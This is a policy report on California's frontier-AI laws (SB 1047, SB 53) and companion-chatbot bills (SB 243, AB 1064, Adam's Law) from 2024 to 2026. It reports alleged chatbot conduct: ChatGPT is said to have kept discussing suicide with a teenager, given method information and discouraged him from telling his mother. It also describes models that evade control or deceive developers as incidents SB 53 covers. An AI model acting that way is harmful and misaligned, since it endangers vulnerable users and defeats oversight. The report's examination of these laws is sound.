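# California's separate bills on frontier AI and on children's companion chatbots, 2024 to 2026

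## Frontier AI bills from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 (2024 to September 2025)

Since 2024, California legislators have written AI safety law in two separate series of bills. They wrote one out of concern that frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and state law identifies them by the amount of computing power used to train them. Legislators wrote the other series out of concern for children who use companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations.

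A California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and guides it through the legislature, and often one or more sponsors, outside organisations that help draft it and campaign for it. The Senate and the Assembly must both pass the same text before it goes to the governor. The governor can strike single items from a spending bill but must sign or veto a policy bill whole, so a governor who objects to one section must either veto the entire bill or win changes before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 he won changes to SB 53 before its final vote.

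### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of these models at a cost above $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable gravity.

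Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

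The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured people who download and modify open models that their copies would contain no "immutable kill switch."

SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

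Under the bill, if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could compare its precautions with those of companies building similar models. Members of the public could not sue under the bill.

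The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group working on AI. Four prominent technology-policy thinkers called the bill "remarkably light-touch" in an open letter that KQED quoted. The industry mostly disagreed. OpenAI opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, and so did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents warned that liability would stifle small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when customers misused their products. Others wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. In *AI safety bill passes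 California Legislature* (2024), Wiener told the Los Angeles Times that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own but thought Congress was unlikely to pass one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

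The first two objections are in tension, since the claim that small models can be as dangerous as large ones supports a wider law, while the claim that the bill burdened harmless uses supports a narrower or lighter one. Newsom did not choose between them. He accepted much of Wiener's case, however, agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing.

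### The working group and the rebuilt bill

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, set out an approach the group called "trust, but verify", in which companies choose their own safety methods but must disclose them, and outsiders are given ways to check. The report did not endorse any bill.

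The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the report at length. The group argued for publishing developers' internal risk findings by drawing a comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer. It proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and stressed independent evaluation of safety practices.

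Wiener already had a second bill, SB 53, moving through the legislature. It was then a modest bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate had passed that version 37-0 in May, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the later bill. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, Wiener added duties for the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, changes that his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expanded bill left out liability from the start, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener ended one social media message about the amendments with "No liability."

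The July version of the bill provided for independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. By 5 September Wiener had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the heaviest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year. Another change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee and wrote the chatbot bill AB 1064, had questioned the figure of 100. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the edits came out of talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but the senator's staff would not say who had asked for which changes.

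### What SB 53 requires

Some accounts of SB 53 still give penalties from the summer drafts, so the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is more reliable. The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

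Everything else hangs on the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's handling of its model must contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
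- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes dangers from information that anyone could find elsewhere and from the federal government's lawful activities. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a companion chatbot that contributed to young users' deaths in separate conversations would most likely fall outside SB 53, however many died.

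Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, whether they use outside evaluators, and how they guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They report risks from models they use only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report, covering items such as a model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

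All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Even if no one is injured, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

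Under SB 53, large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or report what they must, make misleading statements, or break their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its promises, but the law sets no standard for how good those promises have to be, which makes it clearly weaker than SB 1047.

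| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model posing unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | None |
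| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

It is hard to determine how many companies SB 53 covers. San Francisco Public Press counted five in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, using public information as of January 2026, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Outsiders can apply a threshold based on computing power only when they know how much a company used.

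### Who backed it and how it passed

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as their partner on the new bill. Anthropic gave technical help and later supported the bill publicly. In its letter to the committee, the company favored disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also made what is probably the best commercial argument for the law, which is that competitive pressure gives a company reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure unless a legal duty binds its rivals too.

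The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists AI safety groups, unions and organisations that work mainly for children among the bill's supporters. The children's organisations include the Children's Advocacy Institute and Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and lobbies on children's use of technology. Common Sense Media did not sponsor the bill, but its head of AI, Bruce Reed, called it "a triumph for transparency and trust" in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Wiener's office. Some child-safety advocates therefore already supported the frontier bill, even though it contained nothing written for children.

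Opposition to SB 53 was quieter than opposition to SB 1047 had been in 2024. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law. Google took no public position, and Meta started a political fund to resist regulation.

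The three trade groups wanted a 60-day period to correct mistakes and thought $1 million too much for a paperwork error. Their stronger argument was that Wiener had left out small companies with powerful models by tying the main duties to revenue, and they cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This had been Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, and the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is lighter than SB 1047 but hardly better aimed at small, dangerous models. It keeps the 10^26 test, adds a revenue test, and leaves the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions each year from 2027.

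The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025 by 57 votes to 7, according to San Francisco Public Press. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 ayes, possibly because members added their votes after the tally. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto and two weeks before he acted on the chatbot bills SB 243 and AB 1064. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking him for "working with us to refine the legislation."

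### The case that Wiener gave away too much

Critics say that refinement made the law ineffective. San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that injures or kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. This calculation misdescribes the statute, because the fines are for failing to disclose or to follow a framework, not for the disaster itself. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, as Wiener's office says, but it preserves existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue under other applicable laws.

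Other complaints about SB 53 are stronger. A company must report the theft of its model weights only if someone is hurt, although Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that the theft itself is the warning sign. State officials also have no general right to read what companies redact from their published frameworks, a right SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without auditors, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

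Wiener answered that the bill was meant to be "very light touch," and that a serious accident in an unregulated industry would provoke a backlash far worse for innovation. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called SB 53 "evidence-generating policy," arguing that legislators do not yet know which harms will matter most and first need to find out. That is a fair reason to start with disclosure but a weaker one for dropping the audits, since audits also generate evidence and someone has to carry out the "verify" half of the working group's motto.

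SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't need proof, and no one has to have been injured. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees in any role who report a violation of SB 53. A table in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* wrongly marks SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

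The whistleblower protections still have gaps. They don't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI adds that it is unclear which employees count as responsible for safety risks, and that the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though a whistleblower can also sue.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor, defended the narrower wording as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets, and said the companies had feared that too many people would use the protections unfairly. Wiener stressed that the law covers reports about unsafe practices that break no law, which he called "a very bold new step." The law goes further than California's general whistleblower statute, which protects only reports of legal violations. But as the newspaper showed,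 workers in aviation, railways and car manufacturing already had that kind of protection, and in those industries it extends to contractors.

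## The two companion-chatbot bills of 2025: SB 243 signed, AB 1064 vetoed

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a companion-chatbot bill by Senator Steve Padilla of San Diego, and vetoed AB 1064, another by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan were responding to the deaths of two teenagers, whereas Wiener's bills dealt mostly with disasters that had not happened yet.

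### The deaths and the research behind the bills

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) recounts her allegations that the conversations were highly sexualised and that Sewell had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. Padilla cited the boy's death as a reason for his bill.

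Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death and violations of product safety law (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI said it was saddened by his death. It also said its newer model, GPT-5, had made progress on avoiding emotional reliance and reducing sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), according to Fortune (2025). No trial had tested either family's account when the legislature voted two weeks after the Raines sued, but Bauer-Kahan wrote both cases into her bill's findings.

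Alarm grew that year when a leaked copy of Meta's chatbot rules showed that the company had allowed "sensual" conversations with children, as CalMatters noted.

Common Sense Media supplied much of the research that AB 1064's supporters used. In April 2025, its *AI Companions Decoded* announced tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products, carried out with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. The testers obtained sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, including a recipe for napalm, and Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Such tests show what a product can be made to do, but not how often it does so with ordinary teenagers.

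The organisation's survey came closer to measuring ordinary use. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported the answers of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the survey in April and May 2025. It drew 719 respondents from a probability-based panel and 341 from a panel without random recruitment, then weighted the sample to match the national teenage population. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*.

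Of these teenagers, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent used one daily. A third used companions for social purposes, with some overlap: 18 percent to practise conversation, 12 percent for emotional support, 9 percent as a friend and 8 percent for romance or flirting. Among those who had used companions, 33 percent had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation, and 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though over half of the latter group had felt this only once or twice.

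Other results were more reassuring. Eighty percent of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 67 percent of all respondents found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends. Some of the reported use may not have involved companions in the narrow sense. The survey's definition let respondents count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion, and Robb told Education Week (2025) that some might have confused companions with such models in general. Robb still thought that many children were using companions.

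Campaigners for AB 1064 dropped some of the qualifications on these findings. In a Common Sense Media statement (2025), the organization's chief executive, James Steyer, said that "three in four teens use AI companions", although the figure counts anyone who had ever tried one. The supporters' letter said teenagers "often" found the interactions as satisfying as those with real friends, although fewer than a third had said so. The survey is good evidence that use was common. It did not measure whether companions caused depression or self-harm, so the case for urgency rested more on the lawsuits and the product tests.

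### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots by what they can do, not by how companies market them. It exempts bots used only for customer service or technical assistance, game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the exemptions depend on what a bot is used "only" for, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which people use for homework and for company, probably counts as a companion chatbot.

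Under SB 243, operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. They must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. To offer a companion chatbot to users of any age, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

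When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has three further duties:

- to tell the user that they are talking to AI;
- to remind the user, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The last duty is narrower than many accounts suggest. It seems to cover written sexual role-play, which Garcia alleged in her son's case, only if the chatbot tells the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

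From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. The California Assembly's *SB 243* describes a July 2025 draft that would have required them to report how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Those numbers would have been more revealing than a count of referrals alone, which reveals little because a low number could mean either that few users were in danger or that the operator missed most of them.

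Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 53 gives members of the public no comparable right.

SB 243 does not require independent audits. The July draft did, and some law-firm summaries still list them among the law's duties. The law's duties applied from January 2026, except the reporting duty, which starts in July 2027. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) mistakenly gives July 2027 as the effective date of the law.

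### AB 1064 and the argument over a ban

Bauer-Kahan's original bill was much wider. According to Axios's *California's next AI chatbots fight*, it would have restricted social scoring and some facial recognition for children, made developers classify systems by their risk to children, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. Common Sense Media co-sponsored the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta backed it as a "much needed first step."

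On 5 September 2025 Bauer-Kahan narrowed AB 1064 to companion chatbots. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) records that she also dropped the bill's training-data rule and whistleblower protections. A July version had covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a harmful emotional attachment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, but the amended bill no longer listed that harm.

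The final text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), covered a chatbot only if it remembered earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. Bauer-Kahan had borrowed this definition from a New York law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243's definition as slightly broader than New York's, so SB 243 covered more products than AB 1064, though it was the weaker bill.

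An operator could not offer such a chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
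- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires above factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- putting engagement above these safeguards.

Until 2027, the rule would have applied only when the operator actually knew the user was under 18. From then on, the operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise, which in practice would have required some form of age assurance. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

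The dispute over whether AB 1064 amounted to a ban centered on the word "capable." The bill's test was what a chatbot might foreseeably do, whatever precautions the operator had taken. By contrast, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexual content. Because a language model can answer the same question in many ways, no operator can guarantee that it will never give a harmful answer. The only sure way to comply with AB 1064 would have been to keep minors out.

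The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made this point in a letter that the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reprints. It argued that weight-loss tips that help most users could encourage a child's eating disorder that the model had no information about. For the rule against putting validation above accuracy, it gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. CCIA and its allies concluded that companies would shut minors out of general chatbots, including tutors and translation tools.

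Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted only the most harmful features and would still have allowed educational tools. The bill's definition partly supports her, because it covered only chatbots with all three features. A company could apparently have avoided the bill by offering teenagers a version without memory of past conversations. CCIA overlooked this option when it claimed that general models could comply only by excluding everyone under 18.

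Her answer is weaker for chatbots that kept all three features. The bill's findings state that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which makes it hard to argue that a failure was unforeseeable. AB 1064 would probably have kept most companion chatbots away from minors but left plainer chatbots available to them. Common Sense Media had recommended something close to this in April.

### September and October 2025

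The Markup (2025) reported that Common Sense Media backed both bills in the spring. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 243 because of its definition and its private right of action. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, thought the bill would violate the First Amendment.

On 4 September, Padilla amended SB 243 to replace audits with self-reporting, exempt smart speakers and many video game bots, and limit the three-hour reminders to users whom operators knew to be minors. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, withdrew its support. It warned of "a false sense of protection," a phrase close to the one Newsom had used against SB 1047. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support just before the final votes, as Lima-Strong (2025)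 reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The paediatricians feared that the bill would become "an empty gesture" and a poor model for other states.

As the child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243, two industry groups that had opposed both bills, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to favour it as the alternative to AB 1064. TechNet still had concerns about SB 243. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills.

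Each bill's author supported the other bill, and both hoped that Newsom would sign the pair. Both bills passed by wide margins. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). AB 1064 passed the Senate by 31 to 6 and received final Assembly approval by 60 to 8.

Opponents of AB 1064 outspent its supporters, although the records don't show how much of the money concerned that bill. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on California lobbying across many bills, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense Media. The American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on political advertisements over three months, including over two dozen that attacked AB 1064 by name. Bauer-Kahan later told the Daily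 Journal that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The newspaper could not confirm the figure, but found that Google and Meta had sharply increased their spending in the second half of the year and that both had listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on.

Newsom's office had a more direct influence on SB 243. Two people familiar with the talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla had consulted the office on the late amendments, and Padilla described the work as collaborative. Like SB 53, the bill had therefore lost its requirement for independent audits before it reached Newsom. Padilla proposed annual audits in a follow-up bill in 2026 (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

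In his veto message, Newsom wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely and could not do so if the state kept it from them. He pointed to SB 243 as the better foundation and promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026. His concern about the capability test was reasonable, but he proposed no replacement wording. He also overstated SB 243 by saying it required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material.

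After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) quoted Bauer-Kahan accusing him of siding "with Big Tech." TechNet thanked him. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media promised to strengthen the bill and bring it back, and it soon pursued a ballot initiative as well.

The Office of the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025), listed SB 53 among bills to protect children and strengthen the safety of technology. The frontier AI and chatbot bills also shared some supporters, though their legal texts had much less in common. Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, backed AB 1064, and Wiener voted for both chatbot bills.

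### The Raine case under all three bills

Suppose all three bills had been in force while Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that he started with schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in the chatbot, whose memory feature recorded that he was 16. They say that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence. According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes suggested crisis services but kept the conversation going, gave him information about methods, and advised him against confiding in his mother.

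| Alleged fact | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT discussed suicide and gave information about methods | No relevant duty | Operator must have a protocol for preventing such content | No access for a known child if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm |
| It advised him against confiding in his mother | No relevant duty | No specific duty | Discouraging a child from seeking an appropriate adult's help is a listed harm |
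| He used it for nearly four hours a day | No relevant duty | Break reminder after three continuous hours | No time limit |
| OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week | Possible violation if it broke the company's published framework on catastrophic risk | No testing duty | Possible evidence that harm was foreseeable |

SB 53 would have applied to OpenAI as a large frontier developer, but it would have required nothing about these conversations, because one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. The allegation about rushed testing comes closest to what SB 53 covers, but the law would have mattered only if OpenAI had broken a promise about catastrophic risks and GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was large enough to be covered. An employee who warned that the model handled suicidal teenagers badly would not have been reporting a catastrophic risk either.

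A claim by Adam's parents under SB 243 would depend largely on what counts as knowledge and what counts as a protocol. They could argue that OpenAI knew his age because its system had stored it. The company could answer that information in a chatbot's memory does not amount to knowledge within the company. The protocol duty avoids that dispute because it protects users of every age. But the statute requires an operator to maintain a protocol and does not clearly make it liable each time the protocol fails. It also does not require the operator to end a dangerous conversation or alert a parent. OpenAI could point to the crisis referrals, while the family could reply that a protocol that allowed months of such conversations was not one for "preventing" them.

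AB 1064 would have given the family the strongest claim. According to the legislature's analysis, the bill's definition covered the version of ChatGPT that Adam used. His parents cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in single questions but 73.5 percent over longer conversations. If OpenAI knew Adam's age, a failure rate of more than a quarter would have made it very hard for the company to claim that harm was unforeseeable. Companies feared the bill because even a score of 99 percent might not have satisfied it.

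The companion-chatbot bills also leave out harms that SB 53 may cover. If an adult used ChatGPT to get expert help with a biological weapon, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could apply. SB 243 has no rule on weapons, and AB 1064 would have protected only children. The same company and even the same model can fall under both SB 53 and SB 243, but each law covers only the harms it specifies.

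## The ballot-measure deal, Adam's Law and new frontier rules in 2026

A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media tried to bypass him with a ballot initiative, a proposed law that voters decide on directly if its backers gather enough signatures. The campaign led first to an alliance with OpenAI and then to a new bill, which Newsom signed as Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. He had signed two laws on AI auditing the day before.

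### The rival initiatives and the merger

Common Sense Media called its measure the California Kids AI Safety Act. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the measure took much of its wording from AB 1064. It also revived ideas that Bauer-Kahan had cut from her bill, such as sorting AI products for children into four levels of risk and banning the riskiest. Developers would have had to register their products with the Attorney General and commission independent safety audits. A child who suffered actual harm could have sued for $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or for three times the actual damages, whichever was greater. The measure would also have required schools to ban smartphones during lessons.

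OpenAI filed a competing measure in December 2025. CalMatters reported that it mostly repeated SB 243, so passing it would have changed little. But under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter measure.

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and protect those under 18, offer parental controls, assess risks every year and undergo independent audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children, simulated romance with them and claims by a chatbot to be sentient. CalMatters noted that the merger dropped the classroom phone ban and the rule keeping minors off chatbots capable of erotic conversation. Common Sense Media's announcement (2026) listed only investigations and fines by the Attorney General as means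 of enforcement, whereas the group's first measure would have let families sue.

Steyer argued that two competing measures would confuse voters. He also had reason to fear a long fight, because ride-hailing and delivery companies had spent $200 million on one California initiative in 2020.

The merger upset groups that had lobbied for the same bills as Common Sense Media. Two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from protections already in state law. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported their objection that the measure covered only "severe harms" and so overlooked emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. He also found the tactics puzzling, because campaigners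 usually file an overly strong initiative and then bargain it down in the legislature.

In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) said the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

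Bennett also objected that legislators could later change the measure only by a two-thirds vote. California legislators normally cannot amend a voter-approved law without returning to the voters unless the law allows it, so the two-thirds rule was more flexible than the default. Such a majority was also achievable, since both chatbot bills of 2025 had passed each house by more than two-thirds. But the rule would have let a third of either house block corrections to rules for a fast-changing product, which an ordinary law would not. Padilla had a similar worry. He called the merger a significant breakthrough but wanted lawmakers to handle the subject, partly because he believed the measure would amend the state constitution. CalMatters also reported that it would, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* describes a change to ordinary state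 law.

Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI safety for young people, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer the specific complaints.

The two sponsors then halted the initiative. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), both supporters and opponents of the bills that followed preferred legislation to a ballot measure. Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate, while Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. Both bills built on the merged initiative's framework but gave families a right to sue.

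### What Adam's Law requires

The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August. The vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the bill to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

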